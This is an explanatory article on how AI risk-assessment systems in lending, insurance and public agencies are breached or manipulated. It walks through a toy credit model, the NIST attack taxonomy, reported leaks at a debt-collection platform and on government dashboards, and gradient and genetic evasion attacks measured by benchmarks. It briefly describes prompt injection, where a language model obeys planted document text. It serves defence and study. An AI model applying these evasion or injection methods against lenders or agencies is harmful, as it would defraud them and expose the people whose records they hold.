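# Data breaches and adversarial attacks on AI risk assessment

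## How an AI risk assessment works and where it can be attacked

An AI risk assessment is a computer model's estimate of how likely a harmful event is for a person, claim or transaction. The organisation running the model uses the estimate to decide how to handle the case. Lenders estimate the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Insurers estimate what a policy will cost them or whether a claim is false. Hospitals estimate the chance that a patient will get worse, and police forces and welfare agencies estimate the chance that someone will commit fraud or come to harm. To do this, these organisations hold records of the incomes, medical histories, addresses and debts of millions of people. Thieves want the records, and many others, including some of the people being assessed, want to change the result.

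AI risk assessment is already common in finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of the financial firms it surveyed were piloting or using AI to detect fraud, and 54% to model credit risk and underwriting (deciding whether, and on what terms, to lend or insure). Most of the credit work was still being piloted or developed. When asked about the risks of AI, 74% of firms named data privacy and protection, the most common answer, and half named hostile cyber threats that involve AI.

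### One application, from the form to the training data

Consumer credit is the easiest case to follow because US lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone, so outsiders can see more of how the assessment works.

When a person applies to a bank for a car loan, the bank first collects data. Some of it comes from the applicant, such as income and time in the current job, and some from a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing histories. Many lenders now also use data such as rent and utility payments, mobile-phone bills and live bank transactions, according to PYMNTS's *AI's Move From Banking Back Offices to Balance Sheets Warrants Caution*. The source of each item matters for security, since an applicant can misstate an income but cannot edit a bureau's file. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews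 53 studies of attacks on models that read this kind of data, and it counts an attacker's ability to change an item among the things that make an attack realistic or not. An attacker cannot change a date of birth, for example, and has to work with the mutable features, meaning the ones the attacker can change.

Next the bank turns the raw data into features, the separate items of information that the model receives. For example, it adds up an applicant's monthly payments on two credit cards and a student loan, then divides the total by monthly income to get a debt-to-income ratio. Each applicant is one row of a table and each feature is a column, so researchers call this tabular data. The columns depend on one another, so if someone inflates the income without changing the ratio, the two values no longer match and a simple validity check will catch it.

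The model learned its rule from records of earlier borrowers, each labeled by whether the borrower later defaulted. Most bank models use the definition of default in the Basel rules on bank capital, under which a borrower is 90 days past due or unlikely to pay, according to *Regulatory and Legal Framework*, a chapter of an online textbook. Older scoring models add up weighted features. Machine-learning models can also pick up relationships that are nonlinear or that hold only in some contexts, as when a high debt ratio matters less for people with steady cash flow. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with US banks, cites simulations in which such models raised approval rates by as much as 4% at the risk thresholds that mainstream lenders are likely to use. Machine-learning models are also harder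 to check and explain. Smaller banks often get their models from an outside vendor, so people outside the bank may have access to them too.

### A model small enough to work by hand

A toy model with two features makes the remaining steps concrete. Let *d* be the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and *y* the number of years in the current job. The model computes

*z* = −2 + 4*d* − 0.2*y*

where *z* is the log-odds of default: the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. To turn log-odds back into a probability *p*, the lender uses *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). This is logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring. A rise of 0.10 in the debt ratio multiplies the odds of default by about 1.49, and each extra year in the job multiplies them by about 0.82.

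The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 20%, which is the same as refusing when *z* is above −1.39. Take an applicant with *d* = 0.40 and *y* = 2:

*z* = −2 + 4(0.40) − 0.2(2) = −2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.8

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31

The score is 31%, so the lender refuses the loan. Another applicant, with a debt ratio of 0.20 and five years in the job, has *z* = −2.2, which gives a score of about 10%, and the lender approves the loan. The model produces only the score. The decision also depends on a 20% cutoff, a business policy that the lender can change without changing the model.

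A lender that refuses an application then gives its reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending in the US. Its *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notification rule, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons for a refusal must come from factors that the system scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

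One method the CFPB accepts for picking the reasons is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average a debt ratio of 0.30 and three years in the job, which gives *z* = −1.4 and a probability just under 20%. Relative to them, the refused applicant's debt adds 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 to the log-odds and the shorter time in the job adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so debt comes first. On the sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the two reasons would be "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Length of employment".

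A machine-learning model's score is harder to split into the contribution of each feature, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Banks use separate explanation techniques for this, and FinRegLab's framework covers how they check that a technique is reliable for how they use it. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported that, under CFPB guidance issued that year, using proprietary or machine-learning models does not relieve lenders of their adverse action notice duties.

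The last stage takes months or years, as borrowers repay or don't and the lender can compare the outcomes with its predictions. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* made this comparison for accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, and found that a machine-learning model with both bureau and cash-flow data predicted best. The lender then uses its borrowers' outcomes as labels to train the next model. The applicant at 31% adds no label, because the lender refused the loan and never learns whether that person would have repaid it. Everyone who did get a loan slightly influences the next model, including anyone who borrowed for that purpose.

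### Fraud, insurance, medicine and public safety

Other assessments go through much the same stages, but some differences matter to an attacker. A fraud model scores a single payment or claim, sometimes in the second before the money is transferred, and fraudsters try again as soon as one attempt fails. Undetected fraud enters the training data labelled as legitimate. In insurance, much of the evidence, such as photographs of a damaged car or a repair bill, comes from the person making the claim.

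Clinical features come mostly from instruments, laboratories and staff. Patients seldom gain from a false score, though a hospital might if its income depends on how ill its patients appear. Public-safety scores are vulnerable through their labels, because officials record harm or crime where they look for it, and a low score can mean that nobody looks. The person being assessed may not know that a score exists, and so has no refusal letter to learn from.

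A larger difference is between scoring models, which take in a row of features and return a number, and language models, which read documents. A language model can pull the income out of a payslip, summarise a doctor's letter or write an opinion on a claim. Financial firms use both kinds. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 75% had adopted classical machine learning to some degree and 71% generative AI, which includes language models. About half (52%) had adopted agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a database search or an email account. The toy model can only treat an applicant's entry for *y* as a number of years, but a language model receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction and follow it.

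### What attackers want, and what they have to work with

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. It classifies attacks on predictive models by what the attacker wants, what they can control and how much they know.

They recognise three aims. An integrity violation makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, which here means a changed decision. A privacy compromise extracts information the owner meant to keep private, either about the people in the training data or about the workings of the model itself. Leaked personal records and a copied model therefore both count as privacy compromises, although the first harms borrowers and the second harms the lender. An availability breakdown keeps other users from getting timely service.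 An attacker can cause one by corrupting the training data until the model is useless, or by sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to answer. The slow-input method can't work on the toy model, which does two multiplications for any input, but it may work on a large neural network.

As for control, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- **Testing data control** is the power to alter what the finished model reads. Every applicant who fills in a form has some of it.
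- **Training data control** is the power to add or alter examples that the model learns from.
- **Model control** reaches the parameters. Changing the 4 in front of *d* to a 2 would take the applicant from 31% to 17%, and from refusal to approval, with no change to the application.
- **Source code control** reaches the program that trains the model, including software libraries that the lender did not write.
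- **Query access** means sending inputs and reading the answers.
- **Label limit** is really a restriction. The attacker can place records in the training data but cannot choose their labels.

In lending the label limit is weaker than it sounds. Borrowers make their own labels by repaying or defaulting.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, which in the toy model are the numbers −2, 4 and −0.2. Anyone who knows those numbers and the 20% cutoff can work out the lender's decision on paper. With gray-box access, the attacker knows only some of the internals, such as which features the model uses but not their weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they go through interfaces that exist for ordinary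 use, and they recommend white-box tests mainly for finding out how a system performs in the worst case.

A refused borrower starts near the black-box end, but the refusal letter reveals some of the features the model uses. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), a template for refusal letters, states that a scoring system gives a numerical value to each item of information, and then lists the reasons for the refusal. This disclosure could help an attacker, but that is a reasonable risk to accept so that people know why a bank turned them down.

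Attacks are also easier when the system returns a score and allows many queries. An attacker who sees "31%" instead of just "refused" can tell whether a change helped, even if it was too small to flip the decision. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods for fooling a model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Nobody can file a thousand loan applications in their own name without attracting notice, but a broker whose software requests automatic quotes might send that many in an afternoon. Limits on partner and vendor connections therefore probably matter more than any restriction on the public form.

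Set against the pipeline, the attacks enter as follows.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker gets | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and storage | Break-in at the lender or a supplier | Stolen records | Access to the storage system |
| Features | Evasion: altering an application so that the model misjudges it | A changed decision | Control of some inputs |
| Documents | Prompt injection: text that a language model follows as an instruction | A changed decision, or records sent outside | Control of a document's wording |
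| Model | Tampering with parameters or code | Changed decisions or disruption | Model or source code control |
| Score and decision | Model extraction: rebuilding the model from its answers | A copied model | Query access |
| Score and decision | Membership inference: working out whether someone's record was in the training data | A private fact about that person | Query access |
| Score and decision | Inputs that are slow to process | Disruption | Query access |
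| Reasons | Use of the stated factors to guide evasion or extraction | A shorter search | A refusal letter |
| Outcomes and retraining | Poisoning: planting misleading examples | Changed decisions later, or disruption | Control of some training data |

Attackers can combine these methods. Someone who has copied a model can study the copy with white-box access for as long as they like before sending the lender a single altered application.

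### A breach and a leak

Personal information can get out in two ways that call for different defences. One is a breach, in which an intruder gets into the system that stores the data and takes names, incomes and account numbers exactly as the lender held them. The scoring model plays no part. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks on the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity classifications.

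An attacker can extract information from a model without breaking in, by sending queries that the system permits and drawing conclusions from the answers. These conclusions are usually uncertain, but they can still do harm. If a lender trained a model only on people in a debt-relief programme, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data has also shown that the neighbour was in the programme. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods can keep the data secret throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal facts about it to anyone who can query it. How much it reveals depends partly on the model. Three coefficients fitted to thousands of borrowers can hold very little detail about any one person, whereas large neural networks can memorise individual examples.

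Organisations may well guard against one of these and overlook the other. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University, separates weaknesses specific to AI from those of software in general. The researchers interviewed five client organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that they were using AI, or what risks came with it; the rest knew of the risks but had nobody in-house who could assess them. Five interviews are too few to show much about whole industries, but a security team can watch the customer database closely and not realise that customer data might leak through the scoring interface.

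A breach can also make the other attacks easier. An intruder who copies the table of past borrowers gains a form of gray-box access, because the table resembles the model's training data. If the intruder finds the model file, they have white-box access.

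## How stored records are stolen or exposed

An organisation that scores people has good reasons to keep their data in one place. It needs identity papers to confirm who the applicant is and fetch the right credit file, which supplies many of the features. Language models can read transcripts of phone calls, which gives the organisation another reason to keep the recordings. It stores the scores in the same place for whoever handles the case next, and the outcomes for retraining. To join all this, it puts a common identifier on every record, so a thief who gets in finds each person's records already linked.

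The Indian company CreditNirvana sells debt-collection software to lenders. It advertises a platform that merges a lender's records with credit-bureau, utility and tax data, scores every account, and forecasts repayments up to three months ahead. The company says it has more than 62 million accounts under management. Its AI agents phone borrowers, negotiate with them and choose the next step. In an October press release, CreditNirvana (2026) said its new software completes 60–70% of collection cases with no human involved. This is the company's own figure, but whatever the true share, an agent needs a borrower's history to negotiate a repayment, so a lender that automates these calls has to give the software that data.

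### Two flaws in a debt-collection platform

On May 30, 2026, the independent security researcher Eaton Zveare reported two flaws in CreditNirvana's systems to CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes both flaws, drawing on Zveare's November 18 write-up and WIRED's coverage of it.

One flaw was in the AI call centre. CreditNirvana's web page code contained an API key, a secret string that authorises one program to request data from another. Browsers download a page's code to run it, so anyone who opened the page could read the key. The server answered requests that carried the key without checking who had sent them. The page had a login, but Zveare wrote that the sign-in token "was not used at all", and a few edits to the page code were enough to skip the login screen.

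An outsider could reach 315,000 recorded and transcribed calls with customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, along with the AI's suggested next step for each borrower. The outsider could also reach the tools for managing the AI agents and running call campaigns. Access to these tools was arguably worse than access to the recordings, because someone could have used a debt collector's agents to target its own borrowers.

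The defence is to keep the key on the server. The browser sends the user's login, and the server checks it before using its own key to fetch the recording. A company that finds a key in its web pages also has to cancel it, because people who have already downloaded the page still have a copy. Companies are slow to do this. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found that 64% of the working keys and passwords it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). The usual reason, as the article's title suggests, is that cancelling a key might stop something important if nobody has recorded which programs use it. Meanwhile, thieves collect such keys in bulk. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single campaign that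 hit more than 400 organisations, in which the attacker tested and stockpiled the stolen credentials.

The other flaw, in CreditNirvana's main collections platform, exposed 6.6 million accounts, some of which held identity cards and full credit reports. Normally, a sign-in service issues each user a login token, a short message containing the user's name and a digital signature that only the service can produce. The server verifies the signature on every request and reads the user's name from the token. CreditNirvana's server never checked the token and instead read the name from a separate field that the browser filled in. One address on the platform also returned a list of more than 10,000 users without requiring a login. An outsider could pick a name from the list, including an administrator's, and the server would treat the outsider as that person. CERT-In rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10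 for severity and the exposed key 8.7.

Verifying the token would have fixed this flaw, but authentication only establishes who the user is. For the system to be safe, the server must also check, for every record on every request, whether that user is authorised to see it. Otherwise a genuine employee could change the account number in a request and read the file of a borrower they have nothing to do with. The same rule suits an AI agent, which needs one borrower's file for the length of one call and does not need the other 6.6 million.

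According to David, neither Zveare nor WIRED reported that anyone else had used the flaws, and CreditNirvana fixed both on June 2, the day it learned of them. This does not establish that no one misused the data, because requests made with a shared key or under a real employee's name look much like ordinary traffic in a server's logs. David also notes that CreditNirvana and its parent, Perfios, did not answer WIRED's questions.

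CreditNirvana's website also lists several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The audits behind them examine how a company manages security, and an auditor can approve the procedures without trying to get past the login. A lender choosing a supplier should therefore ask for the results of a penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

### Private rows under public charts

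Records can also be exposed without a stolen key or a false name. Many government agencies build public dashboards with Power BI, Microsoft's software for turning data into charts. A visitor's browser sends queries to an API, which returns the numbers for each chart. The API may also answer queries about columns that no chart displays. If a bar chart of cases per county is built from a table with one row per person, a visitor who knows how to write the query may be able to retrieve those rows.

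Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, came across this while trying to get federal hiring figures out of a dashboard, and found the API with help from Anthropic's Claude. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026), published on December 2, reported that Haddad then found nearly 50 government dashboards that left their data open in this way and had column names that looked sensitive. A suggestive column name isn't proof of a leak, and the number of confirmed cases is much smaller. Three dashboard owners have said that personal information was or may have been accessible:

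- The state of Utah, for a dashboard on domestic violence assessments, found no sign that anyone had taken the data.
- El Paso County, Texas, for one on juvenile justice, said it was notifying the people affected.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its occupational safety institute, for one on a health programme for people made ill by the September 11 attacks, reported no evidence of misuse and were still investigating what information was involved.

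The Utah records are risk assessments based on a questionnaire, and no AI appears to have made them. BYU Police's *Lethality Assessment Protocol (LAP)*, a copy of the form, has the responding officer ask the victim 11 questions. Either the answers or the officer's own judgement that the situation may turn deadly can trigger a referral to victim services. Axios' *Utah Senate passes domestic violence threat assessment bill* (2023) noted that the questions include whether the aggressor can get a gun and whether there has been non-fatal strangulation.

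State law requires officers to submit the results. The Department of Public Safety must keep them in a database and give officers "prompt analytical support" (statute text reproduced by WomensLaw). In practice, a state intelligence centre analyses the suspect. The law doesn't call for AI in any of these steps. Police had carried out more than 23,000 assessments by the time the public dashboard opened in August 2025 (KPCW, 2025).

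A paper checklist can therefore produce a set of records as dangerous as any that a machine-learning system needs. An abuser who found a partner's name in it would learn that the partner had talked to the police. Exposure could also damage the assessments, because victims who doubt that their answers will stay private have a reason not to give them. Many cases already go unassessed. SIAC's *Domestic Violence Homicides*, from the state's analysis centre, counted 30 killings related to intimate partners between July 2023 and January 2025. Police had submitted an assessment of that suspect and victim beforehand in only four of them.

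Microsoft says that public access to the underlying dataset is a feature of Power BI, and that the data owner is responsible for keeping personal information out of it. Haddad disagrees, arguing that one such error is a person's mistake but that "at this kind of scale, it's a design problem". Microsoft is right about who can fix a given dashboard, because only the agency decides what to upload. But Haddad better explains why so many agencies made the error, since people who hide a column from a chart naturally assume that the public can't see its data. Even the 2023 Power BI guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, does not seem to mention the problem.

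Whoever is to blame, the agency has to build a separate dataset that contains only totals, such as the number of assessments per county per month, and publish from that. A query for names then fails because the dataset doesn't contain them. Checking authorisation for each record can't help here, because the agency intends to give everyone access.

### Copies held by suppliers

Lenders and insurers also pass records to other companies, and each copy has to be protected. The US loan company Heights Finance stored some customer data on a cloud platform hosted by a third party, and an intruder got into that platform on May 7, 2026. TechRadar's *Loan company breach sees nearly 750,000 users have financial info, SSNs leaked*, which quotes the company's notice to customers, reported that the intruder never reached the loan management system. The stolen copy still held names, addresses, bank account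 numbers, Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers. Heights told Texas regulators that the breach affected more than 730,000 people in that state alone.

The notice was a warning to people who had borrowed from Heights and to people who had only applied for or asked about a loan, some of them through another company. It also covered former borrowers of Curo Management and its related brands. Many of these people probably didn't know Heights still had information about them.

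Minimal collection and minimal retention would reduce a loss like this one. Under minimal collection, an organisation asks for a fact only when it needs it, so someone who asks about interest rates never gives a Social Security number. Under minimal retention, it deletes facts when they have served their purpose. Lenders can't delete everything immediately, because the law requires them to keep applications for a time and they need old outcomes to train new models. But they can leave bank account numbers out of training tables and mailing lists, where the numbers aren't needed.

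An organisation can protect identifiers it must keep through tokenisation, which is unrelated to login tokens. It replaces each Social Security number with a random stand-in and keeps the table linking the two in a separate, closely guarded system. A scoring model can still work with the stand-ins because it uses the identifier only to match records belonging to the same person, and those records share the same stand-in. Someone who steals the scoring data gets stand-ins instead of Social Security numbers and can't use them at a bank.

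The stand-ins have to be random. A lender might instead compute them with an ordinary hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a scrambled string. But a Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a thief with a modern graphics card can run them all through the formula in seconds and look up the matches. Tokenisation also doesn't protect a photograph of a licence or a recorded call in which the borrower reads the number aloud.

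Recorded calls are particularly vulnerable because companies often leave the recording to a specialist. In November 2026, Geffen and Cedras reported in *Your Call Is Being Recorded* that the South African software company Open V had misconfigured a server and left thousands of one customer's calls on the open internet for about two months. Many dealt with medical insurance, and the journalists thought other people had probably found and downloaded the files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* reported that intruders used the management dashboard of an AI call centre in the Middle East to collect 10.2 million exchanges between consumers, staff and AI agents. Hiring software has exposed records too. Krebs on Security (2025) described how a weak password at Paradox.ai, whose chatbot screens job applicants for McDonald's restaurants, exposed 64 million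 records.

An organisation can limit the harm a supplier does by limiting what the supplier can access. A company that phones overdue borrowers needs only this week's overdue accounts, and should lose access to each one when the debt is settled. It also needs separate credentials for each client, so that a password stolen from one lender's project can't be used to open another lender's records. These measures cost money and slow work down, which may be why they are not always followed even when a contract requires them.

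### Why encryption does not stop a valid login

After a breach, companies often point out that they encrypt customer data "at rest", meaning the data on the disk is scrambled and nobody can read it without a key. This works well against someone who steals a drive, or copies a backup file but not the key, but it does very little against someone who logs in.

A loan officer who opens an encrypted file has to see readable text, so the system automatically decrypts the record whenever it receives an authorised request, using a key that it holds or can retrieve. It does the same for an intruder who has the loan officer's password. Encrypting CreditNirvana's recordings on disk would not have protected them from anyone who used the access key in the web page, because the server would have decrypted them before sending them out.

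Organisations can make encryption more effective by applying it to individual fields. For example, if only the program that orders credit reports can decrypt Social Security numbers, an intruder with a debt collector's login can read the account history but not the numbers. An intruder who takes over that program can still read them.

Criminals therefore go after logins. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by Google, described a campaign in the summer of 2026 against dozens of prominent US financial institutions, in which the attackers began by phoning employees and needed no malware to start. A stolen access token can be even more useful than a stolen password, because the token shows that the user has already signed in, and whoever holds a copy can often act as that user until it expires. Pogorelec's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft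 and forgery* (2026) reported that the US standards institute NIST and CISA finalised guidance in September 2026 on protecting cloud tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. Tokens that expire quickly, or that work only on the device they were issued to, are less useful to a thief.

Once an intruder has a working login, the best remaining sign of theft is how much they read. Suppose a debt collector normally opens 80 accounts a day and the system blocks any user who opens more than 500. With one stolen login, copying 6.6 million accounts would take 13,200 days. But CreditNirvana's login flaw allowed an outsider to act as any of more than 10,000 users. If each user could open any account, the thief could spread the copying over 10,000 users, at 660 accounts each, and finish on the second day. The organisation therefore also has to monitor the total opened across all users, and investigate when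 someone opens accounts that nobody assigned to them.

Slow theft by someone with authorised access is harder to catch. In *6 Cents USD per Lookup*, the security company Cyderes investigated an Indian data broker that sold personal details obtained through unauthorised use of identity-checking services. For five rupees, a buyer with a car's number plate could get the owner's name, home address and mobile number. The service could in theory reach the records of more than 350 million vehicles, but Cyderes observed only 1,793 logged queries and found no evidence of large-scale exploitation. That rate would not trigger an alarm for bulk reading. Cyderes also points out that this kind of business leaves no break-in to investigate, so such cases may well be more common than the public record suggests.

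### What thieves can do with a stolen identity

Criminals can use stolen records to apply for credit as someone else. In early September 2026, a service called Nexus began selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licences. *Data breach stories* (Masnick, Cushing and Bode) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs traced the images to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for businesses such as Hertz, FedEx and Target. The sellers claimed they had been copying new scans for over a year, and the number on offer rose by nearly 400,000 in one day. The FBI opened an inquiry into the source of the images.

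A short retention period would have helped less here than at Heights. Deleting each scan after a week limits what an intruder finds on the first day, but this one was apparently copying scans as they came in. It is safer for the business to check the licence on its own device and send only the result, so that no central collection of images exists.

Someone with a scan of a licence and the kind of data taken from Heights has most of the information needed to apply for a loan. In the toy model of the previous section, the applicant refused at 31% could apply in the name of the one approved at 10%, without altering a credit file. The scoring model won't prevent this fraud, since its score may be accurate for the person named on the form. The identity check fails because a lender that accepts a picture of a licence as proof can't tell the licence's owner from someone who bought the scan. Calling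 the owner on a phone number already on file, or comparing the licence photograph with a live video of the applicant, makes the fraud harder.

The published accounts of the two thefts do not trace any false loan application to the stolen records. Such a link would be hard to establish because the lender doesn't learn where a fraudster got a stolen identity. When the loan goes unpaid, the lender may record an ordinary default against the victim. Unless someone corrects it, the victim's credit file gets worse, and the next model learns from a false record in which a borrower with a low debt ratio and a steady job appears to have chosen not to pay.

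## Changing an application to get a better score

Using the toy model, the lender refused an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and two years in the current job. If the applicant writes "six years" on the form instead, the model computes *z* = −2 + 1.6 − 1.2 = −1.6, the probability of default falls from 31% to 17%, and the lender approves the loan. Even five years would have been enough. The applicant did not have to break into any system, and the model worked as designed.

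Researchers call this evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained model produces the output the attacker wants. The attacker searches for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) is an approval, where *x* is the true record and *f* is the lender's decision. A small lie is easier to back up than a large one, and a loan officer who reads the file is less likely to question it.

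To compare changes in different features, researchers put them on a common scale, often by dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation, which reflects how much the feature typically varies between applicants. The refused applicant could also get through by reporting a debt ratio of 0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.10 for debt ratios and four years for job tenure, that is a change of 1.5 standard deviations, while claiming five years in the job is a change of 0.75, half as large. This measure does not account for which lie is easier to get away with, which may matter more in practice.

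### Changes that pass the checks

Many altered records that would fool a model never reach it, because they contradict themselves. A lender calculates the monthly instalment on a loan from three other fields:

instalment = *A* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1)

where *A* is the amount, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. For $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, this gives $332.14. Suppose an attacker's software lowers the instalment to $300, because the model associates small instalments with repayment, and leaves the other fields alone. No such loan exists, and a lender that recomputes the formula will reject the record before the model scores it. A consistent record needs a smaller loan, of about $9,030, or a longer term. Over 60 months the instalment on the full $10,000 drops to $222.44.

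A feasible record is an altered record that still satisfies the rules for real records. Some rules are equations like this one. Others are limits, such as that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Categories have rules too. A model usually receives the card type as a row of columns, and exactly one column must be 1 and the rest 0. Software that changes every number slightly will break this rule, for example by producing a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

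Methods developed for images ignore these constraints, because one pixel can change without requiring changes to its neighbours. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that gives an attack less credit when its records are implausible. An invalid record still earns some credit, which is generous, because a working validity check would reject it.

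An attacker can alter only the mutable features, so a record may be out of reach even if it obeys every rule. Whether a feature is mutable depends on where the lender gets it. Income is mutable if the lender accepts the applicant's own figure, but not if an employer's payroll system supplies it. Some features can also be changed indirectly. If the refused applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,600 a month on debts, overstating the income as $6,400 lowers the debt-to-income ratio from 0.4 to 0.25, even though the lender calculates the ratio itself.

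Researchers disagree about which fields an applicant can influence. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for fraud and credit models, treats the loan amount, income, purpose and term as fields a borrower can influence. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also includes the balance on the applicant's credit cards and the share of the credit limit in use. If the lender reads the card balance from a bureau file, an applicant can't simply type in a new one, but can pay the card down before applying. Paying down a card is very different from typing in a new figure, and may not count as manipulation.

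### Finding the change

The toy model is simple enough that an attacker can calculate the smallest false change that would work. A neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, so attackers use its gradient instead. The gradient shows, for each feature, which way a tiny change would move the model's error and how strongly. In the toy model, the gradient of *z* is 4 for the debt ratio and −0.2 for years in the job for every applicant. In a neural network, it differs from record to record, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

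A projected gradient attack changes a record in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current record and changes the record slightly in the direction that improves the score. If this moves any feature further from its true value than a preset limit, the attacker moves that feature back to the limit, which is called projection. An attack typically takes ten to forty steps. A cruder version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step.

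Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapted this method to tables with rules. They turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the violation. For example, their credit data allow terms of only 36 or 60 months, and open accounts can't exceed total accounts, so the penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

A record with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts, but only 10 accounts in total, has a penalty of 6: 4 for the term and 2 for the accounts. The attacker subtracts the penalty from the quantity the attack is trying to increase, which pushes the search back towards valid records. Small steps rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so after each step the attacker also recalculates fields that must follow a formula, such as the instalment. The attack, called CAPGD, takes smaller steps when progress stalls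 and does not change the 19 fields that the lender controls.

One neural network correctly flagged 68.3% of the loans that borrowers later defaulted on. An older attack that already used penalties did not change that figure, but with these refinements, CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. A lender that tested the network only with the older attack would have concluded that it was safe.

Gradients don't work on the tree models, such as XGBoost, that many lenders and payment companies use. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which splits applicants by yes-or-no questions such as whether income is above $50,000. Raising an income from $42,000 to $42,100 usually changes nothing, because the score jumps only when a value crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker which changes would improve the score.

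The attacker can still send altered records and read the answers. If the system returns a score, Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. If it returns only a decision, HopSkipJump starts from a record on the other side of the decision boundary and works back towards the original, using the answers to estimate where the boundary is. A genetic search keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and retains those that do best at getting a favourable prediction, changing little and breaking no rules.

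Tree models can be attacked even though they have no useful gradient. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran a genetic search of this kind against tree models trained on loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors. The attack cut the share of defaulting loans that XGBoost caught from 67.9% to 10.3%. For a random forest, another tree model, the share fell from 64.6% to 27.5%.

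However, with the settings that Simonetto and colleagues give, this search creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 rounds, so the model has to score about 10,000 records for one application. No applicant could send that many unnoticed, so a serious attacker would run the search on a copy of the model, which the next section covers.

### Building the rules into the attack

To find out how many realistic attacks succeed, a tester can either run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid records afterwards, or enforce the rules during the attack. Zeng and colleagues published FraudBench in August 2026 to measure how much this choice matters, and they found a very large difference between the two methods.

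Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. One contains 1.34 million Lending Club loans, 20% of which ended in default. IEEE-CIS contains about 590,000 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Sparkov contains 1.3 million simulated card payments, and CCFD contains about 285,000 real ones, whose features the publishers scrambled to protect cardholders. The team took a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, which comes to about 26,800 loans and 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments. They ran each main experiment from three random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results.

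The main target was an undefended neural network, and the attack was CAPGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations for each numerical feature. Annual income has a standard deviation of about $61,600 in the similar Lending Club sample that Niewzwaag and colleagues describe, so on that scale an applicant could misstate income by roughly $6,200.

FraudBench compares three protocols, or ways of running the test:

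- **Unconstrained attack.** CAPGD runs with the financial rules switched off, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtering afterwards.** The attack is the same, but the tester discards records that break a rule.
- **Rules built in.** The tester repairs the record after every step. In a stricter version, the tester also freezes the features that a real attacker could not change.

Zeng and colleagues measure performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the model ranks the bad cases at the top of its list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 for Lending Club. The unconstrained attack cut the Lending Club score from 0.308 to 0.105, which is worse than random, but filtering brought it back to 0.306. The next table gives the average number of successful feasible records, which are altered records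 that changed the model's prediction and obeyed the rules.

| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Rules built in | Rules and attacker's limits built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
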